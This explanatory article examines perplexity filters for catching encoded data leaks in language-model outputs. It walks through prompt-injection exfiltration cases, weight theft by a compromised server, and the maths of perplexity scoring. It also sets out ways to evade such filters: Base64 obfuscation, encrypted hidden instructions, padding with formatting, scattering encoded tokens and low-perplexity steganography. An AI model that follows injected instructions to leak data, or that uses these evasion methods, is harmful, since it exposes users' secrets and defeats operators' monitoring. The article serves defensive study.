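# Perplexity filters on language-model outputs as a check for encoded data leaks

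## How can data leave through a language model's output?

A perplexity filter screens the text that a large language model produces and flags passages that look improbable as language. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can compute the perplexity of any piece of text, a number that is low when the text is predictable and high when it is surprising. Security researchers are interested in perplexity because data encoded for smuggling seldom reads like an ordinary reply. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed the filter as a way to detect the theft of an AI company's own model, and suggested running a small language model over everything that leaves the company's servers.

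Exfiltration means moving data out of a system to someone who is not entitled to it. Most methods predate language models, and a company can block many of them. Model output is harder to block because the system is meant to send text to outsiders. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that an operator can watch and slow the flow of text, but cannot stop it entirely while the server still has to answer its clients. Researchers have mostly tested perplexity filters on prompts, the text that goes into a model, so a published result may concern prompts rather than outputs.

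### Tokens and output channels

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula as p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where z_i is the score of token i and T is the "temperature", a setting that concentrates the probability on the top candidate when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. The software then draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all the probability will be on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it will be spread over hundreds of nouns after "She bought a". Because every token has a probability, a program can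 measure how surprising a text is. At many positions several tokens would do about equally well, so whoever chooses among them can use the choice to encode a message.

An output channel is any route by which generated text, or an action it triggers, reaches somebody outside. The most obvious is the reply in the chat window. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists others that researchers have demonstrated. A model can write an image tag whose web address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen data. The user's browser sends the data to that server when it requests the image, without a click. An ordinary link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it. If the application gives the model tools (functions that send mail, search the web or write to a code repository), the data can leave in the arguments of a tool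 call. An attacker who can observe whether a tool ran learns one bit from that alone.

Several of these channels never appear on the user's screen. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites routinely log the URLs people request, so a URL fetched in the background can reveal an email address or a document title even when the visible reply contains nothing sensitive. Code that a model writes can also leak data, because it can open its own connection when it runs. OpenAI therefore runs the small applications that ChatGPT builds in a sandbox (an isolated environment), which detects unexpected communications and asks for the user's consent.

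A leak does not need a connection to the attacker either. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security recovered secrets from an automated coding assistant in Anthropic's public repository. The assistant read a bug report he had prepared, ran commands from it and posted the results on the thread. By the last round of fixes, his method made no outbound connection to an attacker and left nothing in the logs. A filter that covers only chat replies would miss most of these routes.

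### Two cases: small secrets and stolen models

In case A, an attacker induces the model itself to send out data it can access, without anyone having tampered with the software. The most common method is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads make it act against its user's wishes. For example, when a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the application combines the page's text and the user's request into one input. If the page contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, perhaps in white letters on a white background, the model may act on it. Models have this weakness because they cannot reliably tell a legitimate instruction from an attacker's, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026). Microsoft says that prompt injection of this kind is among the most widely used techniques in the AI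 vulnerabilities people report to the company, and that theft of the user's data is one of its most widely reported effects.

The attacker in case A wants a small amount of data. A password is a dozen characters long, and a 2,000-character email is about two kilobytes.

In one case, an attacker has taken control of the server that runs the model and replaces its outputs to smuggle out the model's weights. The weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them has a copy of the model. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as a game between an attacker and a warden. The attacker can alter every outgoing message, and an accomplice outside poses as a customer, sends whatever queries suit the scheme and collects the replies. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has no other way to get data out, such as a stolen disk or a signal in the timing of replies, and that every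 outgoing message must answer a logged request.

Model weights are very large. Karvonen puts those of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at two terabytes, as much as a billion of the two-kilobyte emails above. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* bases a defence on this size, a cap on the total data that may leave the servers. The cap would do little to protect dissidents' emails or source code, which are much smaller. Legitimate traffic has also grown large, which weakens the defence for weights. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate that inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, now send out on the order of one terabyte of tokens a day. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would need about a day to remove a one-terabyte model.

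Whether a leak succeeds in case B therefore depends largely on its speed, and a defence can work just by slowing it down. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three kinds of leak. The first finishes before anyone can react, such as when ten thousand compromised servers each send a ten-thousandth of the weights. The second takes days or weeks, during which a security team may step in. The third is so slow that the model is out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

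There is no such reassurance in case A. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge this about their own monitor, which checks outputs by re-running the model on a trusted machine. They report that some attacks carrying a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped it over 250 responses, and that such low rates could slow the theft of weights but would not stop the theft of small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes about 8,500 tokens, or a handful of long replies, while leaking two terabytes of weights takes more than 500 trillion tokens.

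The cases also differ in who picks the tokens. A case B attacker sees the model's probabilities at every step and can choose each token to get past the filter he expects. A case A attacker can only give the model instructions and hope it follows them, which probably favours crude encodings, at least where the model has no tool for running code. The cases can overlap, because a compromised server can leak private prompts as well as weights, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note. A defence against such an attacker has to handle small amounts of data, as in case A, encoded with the skill possible in case B.

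### Four forms a leak can take

A fluency score such as perplexity could in principle detect two of the four forms, encoded text and apparent gibberish. It would catch plain text only by accident and would almost never catch data hidden in fluent text.

Data can leave as unencoded plain text. If an assistant forwards a private email word for word, the output is ordinary English, and its perplexity will be much like that of any legitimate email. Data that was never language is an exception. A random password is surprising in any context, and weights written out as digits would fill many pages with numbers. Rinberg and colleagues observe that a simple pattern-matching rule that flags long runs of digits would be enough to catch such weights.

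Encoded text is text rewritten by a rule so that its content cannot be read directly. Base64, the most common example, turns every three bytes of data into four characters, using letters, digits and a couple of symbols, and anyone who recognises it can decode it. A content check that looks for particular words will miss the string, but the string doesn't resemble a sentence either, so a perplexity filter is most obviously useful against this kind of encoding. Other encodings use real words. For example, a thief can assign a word to each number and send a list of words, which gets past a rule that looks for digits. A language model would still assign the list a high perplexity, because no writer would put the words in that order.

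Apparent gibberish is output with no visible rule, such as encrypted or compressed data. Encryption is technically a kind of encoding, but a screening tool can decode Base64 and read the contents, whereas without the key it can only detect that encrypted text looks like noise. A high perplexity score indicates the same thing, and doesn't show whether the noise is a leak, a malfunction or a random string the user asked for.

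The last form is steganography, which hides a message inside text or data that looks ordinary. The textbook example changes the least significant bits of an image's pixels, which leaves the picture looking the same. In text, the sender can encode bits by choosing among likely next tokens. Where "big" and "large" would both fit, "big" can stand for 0 and "large" for 1, and a recipient who knows the convention can read off the bits. The model might well have chosen the same words without a hidden message. On perplexity filters, Rinberg and colleagues say that a capable attacker can confine changes to words that keep the perplexity of the whole sequence low.

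### Two reported incidents

Both incidents belong to case A, and in both the evidence is a demonstration by a security firm, with no known victims.

Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, made by a company called Perplexity (the name is unrelated to the filter). *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* (Gispan, 2025) reports that researchers at LayerX, a browser-security firm, built a link that passed instructions to the assistant when a user clicked on it. In their tests, the assistant collected emails and calendar entries from the user's connected accounts and sent them to a LayerX server. Comet had safeguards against sending sensitive data out directly, but they failed when the instructions told the assistant to convert the data to Base64 first. LayerX's head of research, Michelle Levy, told The Hacker News (2025) that "trivial obfuscation can bypass data exfiltration checks". According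 to Gispan, LayerX reported the problem to Perplexity in August 2025, and the company replied that it could not identify any security impact.

This finding concerns output, and it is close to a case where one would want a perplexity filter, since the safeguards could not handle unreadable data. Whether a filter would have caught the encoded data depends on where the filter was placed. If the model wrote the Base64 itself, token by token, a filter on its output could have scored the string. If the model wrote a program that did the encoding, its own output was ordinary code, and the encoded string appeared only in the program's network request.

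The August 2026 finding about Grok, xAI's chatbot, also involves encryption, but in the model's input. The security firm Adversa AI found that a web page could carry encrypted instructions that the guardrails could not read. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it would decrypt the instructions with its code-running tool and act on them. Grok then loaded, without asking, a web address containing the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*. Malwarebytes reported that the data included the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history. Adversa AI informed xAI on 3 June and had received no response when it published. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), relaying a report by Ars Technica, said on 20 August that Grok was still leaking data.

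In the Grok attack, the improbable text was in the input, which an output filter doesn't check. The personal details left in a web address, and a name or a town is not an improbable string. The same researchers also tried their method on Google's Gemini, which did return encrypted output. That output contained material the model normally refuses to write and no stolen data, but SecurityWeek notes that a hidden instruction could tell a model to re-encrypt its output to get it past the output guardrails too.

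### Terms for judging a filter

A filter that produces a score needs a rule for acting on it, and three terms are commonly used to describe how well the rule works.

- The threshold is the score above which the filter flags an output.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate outputs that the filter flags.
- The base rate is the share of all outputs that really carry a leak.

Operators usually set the threshold by choosing a false positive rate they will accept. Rinberg and colleagues, for example, run their test of whether a token is genuine on harmless traffic and set the threshold that produces the chosen rate. A stricter threshold catches more leaks but interrupts more innocent users. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking, so these interruptions can weaken security as well as inconvenience users. Operators can't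 control the base rate, which is the share of outputs that contain leaks. When leaks are very rare, most flagged outputs can be innocent even if the false positive rate is low.

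## What does perplexity measure, and why does encoded text usually score high?

Perplexity measures how well a language model, called the reference model, predicts a text, averaged over the text's tokens. The reference model may be the generating model, which wrote the text, or a separate and usually smaller one. It processes the finished text from left to right, and at each position the filter looks up the probability that the model assigned to the token that comes next.

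### From probabilities to a score

The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability:

s_i = −log₂ p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Here x_i is the token at position i, and the vertical bar means "given the tokens before it". The unit is the bit. A token that the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0, and every halving of the probability adds one bit, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives 10. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisals simply add up. Dividing the total by the number of tokens, N, gives the mean surprisal, and perplexity is 2 raised to that power:

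mean surprisal = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N) / N

perplexity = 2^(mean surprisal)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "She drank hot tea" probabilities of 1/16, 1/64, 1/32 and 1/2, each given any tokens before it. The surprisals are 4, 6, 5 and 1 bits. Their mean is 4 bits, so the perplexity is 2⁴ = 16. The perplexity would be the same if the model had 16 equally likely tokens to choose from at every step.

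If the sentence ends instead in "gravel", to which the model gives a probability of 1/131,072, or 17 bits, the total rises to 32 bits, the mean to 8 and the perplexity to 256. One unlikely word multiplies the perplexity by sixteen only because the sentence is so short. In a 400-token reply whose other tokens average 4 bits, the same word would raise the mean from 4 to about 4.03.

Some authors use natural logarithms and raise e, rather than 2, to the mean. This gives the same perplexity, but the mean is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. For example, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token for English text, which is about 3.7 bits and a perplexity of 13.

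A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent as about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. Scores can be higher than this when a model gives the actual tokens even lower probabilities.

### How predictable is ordinary text?

The best measurements come from research on data compression. Arithmetic coding can use a language model's probabilities to store a text in almost exactly as many bits as its total surprisal. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the expected excess at no more than two bits for a whole sequence. Compression results for language models are therefore also measurements of mean surprisal. Most of these studies scored books,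 web pages and other stored text rather than prompts or outputs, but their figures show what a filter would compare a leak against.

*Real-Time Text Transmission via LLM-Based Entropy Coding over Fixed-Rate Channels* (Kunde, Chamberland and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of very different sizes on the same texts, 10,000 tokens from each of five classic books. GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, needed 50% more bits per token than Llama 3.2, which has about 3.2 billion. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) scores dozens of open models on a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers in several languages. Those with 7 to 8 billion parameters needed between 2.82 and 3.16 bits per token. Zhang and colleagues report compressed size as a percentage of the original. Multiplying that percentage by 8 gives bits per character, because each character of the original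 file takes 8 bits.

| Text | Reference model | Bits per token | Bits per character | Perplexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five classic books | GPT-2 | 5.60 | 1.47 | 49 | Kunde and colleagues |
| Five classic books | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.77 | 0.91 | 14 | Kunde and colleagues |
| Mixed text | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.82 | – | 7 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Wikipedia | Llama 3 8B | – | 0.65 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
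| Competition mathematics | Llama 3 8B | – | 0.55 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| Python code | Llama 3 8B | – | 0.45 | – | Zhang and colleagues |

Code and mathematics are more predictable than prose, at least per character. Verse is less predictable than prose. Under Llama 3.2, Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* took 4.58 bits per token, while *Frankenstein* took 3.49. Models divide text into tokens differently, so bits per character are the fairer basis for comparing them. But a perplexity filter works per token, so a threshold chosen for one reference model will not carry over to another.

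The figures in the table probably make text look a little more predictable than it usually is, since models have often seen famous texts in training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, going from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to the 8-billion one reduced the compressed size of Wikipedia only from 9.2% to 8.2%, but that of Shakespeare from 14.0% to 4.7%, most likely because the larger model had memorised much of it. A private email written yesterday would not be in the training data, so memorisation would not make it more predictable.

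Less evidence exists on text that models write, which is what an output filter would read. In *Haiku to Opus*, Rinberg and colleagues compressed single answers from language models to about 7% of their original size, close to the figure for Wikipedia. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) compares 197 long pieces of prose by GPT-5 with human prose from out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg, and finds 0.74 bits per character for the model and 0.77 for the humans. The method reduces all text to lower-case letters and spaces and uses a statistical estimator instead of a language model, so the two numbers can be compared with each other but not with the table. They suggest that legitimate prose outputs will be about as predictable as human writing, and perhaps slightly more so.

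Gibberish scores far higher than ordinary text. In a personal blog post, Lezza measured the perplexity of single sentences as a check on prompts, using a small model, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters. A stock sentence about a quick brown fox scored 3.57, a technical one about machine learning 26.52, and one containing the non-words "xzqw" and "mflkj" 445.24. These are only illustrations, with one example of each kind, but even the two ordinary sentences differed sevenfold.

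### Why random data must score high

Suppose a source produces text according to some true distribution p, and the reference model predicts it with a distribution q. The average surprisal then splits into two parts, as Kunde and colleagues set out:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D_KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the source, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows exactly how the source works. D_KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra average surprisal caused by the mismatch between the model and the source. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so no reference model can bring the average surprisal below H(p).

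For random data H(p) is large. Base64 uses 64 different characters, and random data makes them equally likely, so each carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Assume that the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, cuts the string into pieces of two characters on average. Each token then carries 12 bits on average, so the perplexity is at least 2¹² = 4,096. By comparison, Llama 3.2 gave the classic books a perplexity of about 14. To see why a model can't do better on average, suppose every piece is exactly two characters. There are then 64 × 64 = 4,096 equally likely pairs, and because their probabilities must sum to at most 1, a model that has assigned all of its probability can raise one pair's share only by lowering the others'.

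The bound holds for the average over many random strings, so a single string's total surprisal could fall below it by chance. The probability that it falls k or more bits below the string's true information content is at most 2^−k. For example, a string of 1,000 random Base64 characters holds 6,000 bits, and the chance that its total surprisal is 5,980 bits or less is below one in a million.

Encrypted data behaves the same way for any model that lacks the key, and well-compressed data does too, roughly. In case B, if the attacker compresses or encrypts the weights before sending them as undisguised Base64, the filter therefore does not depend on the reference model being capable or on Base64 being absent from its training data.

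However, random data has high perplexity only when it is densely packed. The bound fixes the bits per character, while the filter scores bits per token. Random decimal digits carry only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits each. If a tokenizer makes every digit a separate token, a model that has recognised a run of digits can predict it with a perplexity of 10, lower than that of the classic books. Encoding data as digits makes the output longer, and the digit rule mentioned earlier would catch it.

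### Why encoded plain text is different

An email in Base64 contains much less information than random data of the same length in Base64, even though the two look alike at a glance. Encoding applies a fixed rule to a text, which adds no information except which rule was used. For example, a shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. There are 25 possible shifts, so identifying the right one takes less than 5 bits, however long the message is. Anyone who knows the rule and can predict the original text can predict the encoded version equally well.

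The arithmetic leads to an odd result. Take a passage of English that comes to 128 tokens, and assume 2 bits per token, a little below the measured values above. The passage holds 256 bits and has a perplexity of 2² = 4. A shift cipher makes unfamiliar letter strings that the tokenizer has to break into smaller pieces, 294 of them in an example from Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, which is also where the figure of 128 comes from. The information is still 256 bits, now spread over more than twice as many tokens:

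256 / 294 ≈ 0.87 bits per token, and 2^0.87 ≈ 1.8

A reference model that has recognised the cipher and can undo it as it reads therefore assigns the encoded passage a *lower* perplexity than the original. Adding 5 bits for the shift hardly changes this, and neither does assuming a different number of bits per token for English. At 3 bits per token, the original would have a perplexity of 8 and the encoded version about 2.5.

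The result for Base64 is similar. At the 0.91 bits per character that Llama 3.2 achieved on the classic books, three characters of English hold about 2.7 bits. Base64 encodes them as four characters, which hold roughly 0.7 bits each, compared with 6 bits for a random Base64 character. With two characters per token, a model that decoded perfectly would have a perplexity of about 2.6 on the encoded text, compared with 4,096 on a random string.

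Real reference models still usually give encoded text a high score because they fail to decode it. In the formula, H(p) is small and the mismatch penalty makes up nearly the whole score. If a model that couldn't decode the cipher at all needed, say, 6 bits for each of the 294 tokens, the total would be 1,764 bits, with 256 from the message and 1,508 from the model's failure to decode it. The perplexity would be 64, and a filter might well flag the text. But the 1,508 bits depend on the model, so a better model would have a smaller penalty.

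How fast this protection weakens is an empirical question. Zychlinski and Kainan, discussing attacks on prompts, point out that attackers already hide instructions in ciphers because many language models can read them. But a model may be able to answer a message in cipher without being able to predict every token of it. It also has to read some of the string before it can tell which rule is in use, and a short encoded secret may end before then. A capable reference model is most likely to give encoded text a low perplexity when the passage is long and the encoding is common.

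The attacker in case A may be more likely to get past this filter with a simple textbook cipher than with proper encryption. Properly encrypted text has high perplexity under every model that lacks the key, while text in a simple cipher has high perplexity only under models that can't read the cipher.

### Which reference model, and what should it see?

A larger reference model predicts legitimate text better and so gives it lower, steadier scores, which makes gibberish easier to tell apart. It also takes more compute to run on every output and is more likely to decode encoded text, which can lower that text's score too. Training also matters. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues halved the compressed size of model-written text by adding small sets of extra weights trained on that particular kind of text, so a reference model tuned to an operator's own traffic could give ordinary replies much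 lower scores. Yuan and colleagues found that training a raw model to be a chatbot makes it worse at predicting plain text, but they tested it on documents, and the effect could be the reverse for chatbot replies.

The temperature setting also affects the score. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, lowering it from 1 to 0.7 made one 8-billion-parameter model more confident in its top guesses, but its mean surprisal rose from 2.87 to 3.17 bits because wrong guesses added so much more surprisal. An operator who changes the setting has to choose the threshold again.

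The larger decision is how much of the conversation to give the reference model before scoring. The probabilities in the formula depend on all the preceding text, and the operator can include or leave out the user's request and any documents or web pages the generating model was given. More context generally lowers surprisal. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that average surprisal on web text kept falling as context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. The gains at that range are small. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, doubling the sample length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowered the surprisal for Llama 3.1 8B from 2.82 to 2.75 bits. Both studies used the earlier part of the same document as context. Including a request for a particular answer could lower that answer's surprisal much more.

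In case A this works against the defender. Suppose an assistant follows a hidden instruction to convert an email to Base64 and print it. The generating model chose each token by drawing from its own probabilities. If the same model then scores the output given the same conversation and at the same temperature, p and q are identical and the mismatch penalty vanishes on average. Only the model's own uncertainty remains, and it is low in a mechanical conversion, where each step has one right answer. The encoded email could score lower than an ordinary friendly reply, where many wordings would do. This is a deduction from the formula, not a measurement, but it seems unlikely to be far wrong unless the model is poor at Base64 and often uncertain about the next character.

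Random secrets can become predictable in the same way. The bound of 6 bits per Base64 character applies only to a model that hasn't seen the string. In case A, the generating model has usually just read the password or encryption key, so copying it is as predictable as copying any other text.

A separate reference model that sees only the output is better placed to detect encoded text, because it has neither the instruction nor the original email. Unless it can decode the string unaided, the full perplexity penalty applies again. For case A, an operator would therefore want to withhold the conversation from the reference model, and probably to choose a model that is not too good at ciphers. However, withholding the conversation also removes the context that would explain legitimate but unusual replies, such as a Base64 string the user asked for.

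In Case B, the attacker has replaced the generating model's tokens with tokens determined by his stolen data, which has nothing to do with what the model was about to write. His distribution differs from the model's, so the penalty is positive even when the generating model does the scoring with the full conversation. More context helps the defender, because it makes the genuine reply more predictable and a substitute easier to spot. The attacker's accomplice gains little by sending a request that makes noise look natural, such as a request for a page of random characters. That might explain the output to a human reviewer, but the accomplice doesn't have the weights and can't put them in the prompt, so each random Base64 character still adds at least 6 bits of surprisal on average. The attacker can still keep to likely tokens, but that limits how many bits he can hide in each.

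An operator worried about both cases could score every output twice, once with the conversation and once without. Neither score would help if the attacker in case A skipped the encoding. The formula doesn't account for who is allowed to read the text, so secrets leaked in plain language score as ordinary text.

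## How is a perplexity filter built, and how well does it pick out encoded text?

A perplexity filter uses the scores described above to decide whether a piece of text may go out. Alon and Kamfonas, and separately Jain and colleagues, proposed such filters in 2023 to catch attacks in prompts. An operator who wants to screen outputs can follow the same steps:

1. Choose the text to score, which may be the whole reply, a single link in it or one argument of a tool call.
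2. Strip out formatting code such as HTML tags, after setting aside any web addresses inside it.
3. Split the text into tokens with the reference model's tokenizer.
4. Run the reference model over the tokens and record the surprisal of each.
5. Combine the surprisals into one score, such as the perplexity of the whole text or of its most surprising window.
6. Compare the score with the threshold. If it is higher, block the text or send it to a human reviewer.

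The operator sets the threshold in advance by running the first five steps on a large sample of legitimate traffic. With 100,000 sample replies and an accepted false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the score that only the 100 highest-scoring replies exceed. The sample has to resemble the traffic the filter will screen. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) reports that technical documentation, specialist jargon and multilingual text can all raise the perplexity of a harmless prompt. A sample without such text would give too low a threshold.

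The filter in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) scores only the part of a prompt that an attacker could have written, such as an email the model has retrieved. The equivalent for outputs is to score web addresses and tool arguments separately from the surrounding prose, because an attacker can use them to send data out automatically. These addresses and arguments also need their own thresholds. The paper lists code, URLs and mathematics as naturally high in perplexity, so a threshold set on prose would flag many ordinary links.

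### Before release or afterwards?

A filter can score an output before anyone outside receives it, or score it later from the logs. Scoring before release can prevent a leak, but it causes a delay. Chat interfaces usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so the filter has to hold back at least a few tokens at a time. A filter that scores whole replies has to hold back everything until the end. Tool calls are easier to delay because the software can't run a call until the model has finished writing it. If a reply contains images or links that load automatically, the filter has to check it before it reaches the browser.

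The filter needs a separate reference model in both case A and case B, even though reusing the generating model's own probabilities would take almost no extra computation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that a model already computes the necessary probabilities for prompts during normal operation, and the same is true of every token it writes. In case A, these probabilities are unsuitable for catching encoded secrets because the generating model computes them from the whole conversation, as explained earlier. In case B, the attacker controls the server and could report false probabilities, so the reference model has to run on a machine the attacker doesn't control. Using a reference model requires a second pass over the text, but a model can read a finished text much faster than it can write one because it processes all the tokens at once.

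Scoring from logs removes the time pressure. The operator can use a larger reference model and add up scores over thousands of replies to the same account, where a small excess that means nothing in one reply might become noticeable. But by then the data has already leaked. The operator can still change a leaked password, but can't recall a leaked email. Scoring from logs is more useful against the theft of model weights if the theft takes days or weeks, because an alarm on the second day can still stop most of it.

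### Whole texts and windows

Averaging over a whole reply can hide a short encoded passage. Suppose a reply contains 480 ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of 2 bits and 20 tokens of random Base64, in two-character pieces, with the average of 12 bits derived earlier. The mean is (960 + 240) / 500 = 2.4 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of about 5.3. Without the encoded passage, the perplexity would be 4. Perplexity varies far more than that between ordinary texts, so no sensible threshold would separate the two replies.

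A windowed filter computes the perplexity of each short run of tokens and keeps the highest value. With windows of 10 tokens, a window wholly inside the encoded passage has a mean of 12 bits per token and a perplexity of 4,096, while one half inside has a mean of 7 bits and a perplexity of 128. If k of the w tokens in a window are encoded, the mean in this example is 2 + 10k/w bits. Three encoded tokens would therefore raise a 10-token window only to 5 bits, or a perplexity of 32, which a rare name or a part number could also produce.

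*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that dilution happens in practice. The paper covers text that people publish to sabotage the training of AI models, not prompts or outputs. One test used film reviews into which attackers had inserted a rare word as a trigger. A perplexity filter that scored each review as a whole let through only 3.4 percentage points fewer of the altered reviews than of the originals. In another case, an otherwise fluent document passed even though it contained the deliberately scrambled phrase "serves success, your not your comfort".

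Checking a reply window by window raises the risk of false alarms, because a long text gives the filter many chances to make a mistake. A 500-token reply contains 491 overlapping windows of 10 tokens. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold by accident, the filter would flag 4.8% of legitimate replies of that length. Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the operator still has to set the threshold using the highest window perplexity in each sample reply, rather than the perplexities of individual windows. Long replies will trigger the filter more often than short ones unless the threshold rises with length.

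### How HTML tags hide junk text

Predictable formatting can dilute a score just as predictable prose can. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured this on pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps AI companies' crawlers in an endless maze of junk pages. Nepenthes writes its text with a Markov chain, which chooses each word based on what followed the preceding words in a sample text, so the output is plausible over a few words but makes no sense over a paragraph. The researchers generated 2,000 pages from a chain trained on old books and 2,000 from one trained on web text, and scored them with DistilGPT2, a small language model.

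With the HTML tags left in, 68.1% of the book-based pages and 23.4% of the web-based pages passed the perplexity filter. Removing the tags, which did not change the text a reader would see, cut the pass rates to 1.2% and 1.1%. The median perplexity roughly doubled, so the tags had been lowering the mean surprisal by about one bit per token.

Chatbot replies contain a lot of similar material, such as table borders, list markers and the field names in a tool call. An attacker in case A could ask for more of it, for example by telling the model to put each piece of an encoded secret in its own table row. This is why the filter in the list of steps removes formatting before scoring. But deleting whole tags would also delete the web addresses inside image tags, and loading an image from such an address is one of the best-known ways to send data out. The filter therefore has to extract addresses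 before it deletes the tags, and score them separately.

### Scoring tokens with their neighbours

A fixed window may be too long for one encoded passage and too short for another. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, let the data decide where a suspicious passage begins and ends. They wanted to find adversarial suffixes in prompts, strings of near-gibberish that a search program appends to a harmful request to make a model comply. Their method labels every token either ordinary (c = 0) or suspicious (c = 1), and chooses the labels with the lowest total cost:

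cost = Σ [(1 − c_i)·s_i + c_i·log₂ V] + λ·Σ |c_{i+1} − c_i| + μ·Σ c_i

In the first term, a token labelled ordinary adds its surprisal, s_i, and a token labelled suspicious adds log₂ V, the surprisal it would have if drawn at random from all V printable tokens. The second term adds a penalty of λ every time the label changes, so that one rare word in a normal sentence isn't labelled a suspicious passage by itself. The third term adjusts how readily the method labels tokens suspicious. Dynamic programming finds the labelling with the lowest total in time proportional to the length of the text.

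GPT-2, the reference model in the main experiment, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so log₂ V is about 15.6 bits. The default settings, converted to bits, are λ = 28.9 and μ = −1.4. A token therefore counts as evidence of an attack only if its surprisal exceeds about 14.2 bits (15.6 − 1.4). If the tokens of a suffix average 20 bits of surprisal, each contributes about 5.8 bits of evidence, and it takes 5 of them at the end of a text to offset the 28.9-bit penalty for one change of label. In the middle of a text, the label has to change twice, so it takes 10.

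Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 requests with suffixes and 107 without. It classified all 214 correctly, both with the smallest version of GPT-2 and with each of seven larger models. A variant that outputs probabilities gave one plain request a 99.997% chance of being clean, and gave the same request with a suffix a chance of about 1 in 10²⁷. The method was slightly less accurate at finding the exact tokens. With the default settings and the smallest model, 89% of the tokens it marked belonged to a suffix, and it marked 98% of all suffix tokens. After the researchers tuned the settings for each model, 99% of the tokens marked with the smallest model belonged to a suffix, but the share of suffix tokens it found fell to 96%. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters reached almost 100% on both measures after tuning.

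The perfect score is limited evidence because the test included only 107 clean prompts. Even with no false alarms among them, the actual false positive rate could be close to 3%. The clean prompts were also all short, plain requests, which made them easy to tell from gibberish. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* describes a harder test in which the harmless prompts have perplexities similar to those of the attacks. Hu and colleagues also tuned their settings by trying many combinations, and they don't mention checking the result on separate data.

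The method also assumes that suspicious tokens come from the whole vocabulary, which suits adversarial suffixes but not Base64, whose tokens come from a much smaller set. A reference model that predicted random Base64 as well as possible would give it 12 bits of surprisal per token, below the 14.2 needed, so the filter would never flag Base64 of any length. GPT-2 would predict it less well and might give it enough surprisal to exceed the threshold, but an operator looking for encoded data would do better to lower the threshold. The penalty for changing labels also relies on suspicious tokens being grouped together. An attacker could scatter them through a reply so that no passage is suspicious enough to outweigh the penalty.

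### Counting pairs of tokens

A reference model doesn't have to be a neural network. An n-gram model is a table of how often each sequence of n tokens occurs in a large collection of text. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, use pairs of tokens, or bigrams, which they counted in about a trillion tokens of books, web pages, code, scientific papers and forum posts. The probability of token b after token a is

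P(b | a) = count(a, b) / count(a)

They add 1 to every pair's count so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. Their filter slides an eight-token window over the text. It calculates each window's perplexity by multiplying 1/P for the seven pairs and taking the seventh root. Each step is a table lookup and needs no graphics processor. An analyst can also see which pairs caused a high score and how rare they are.

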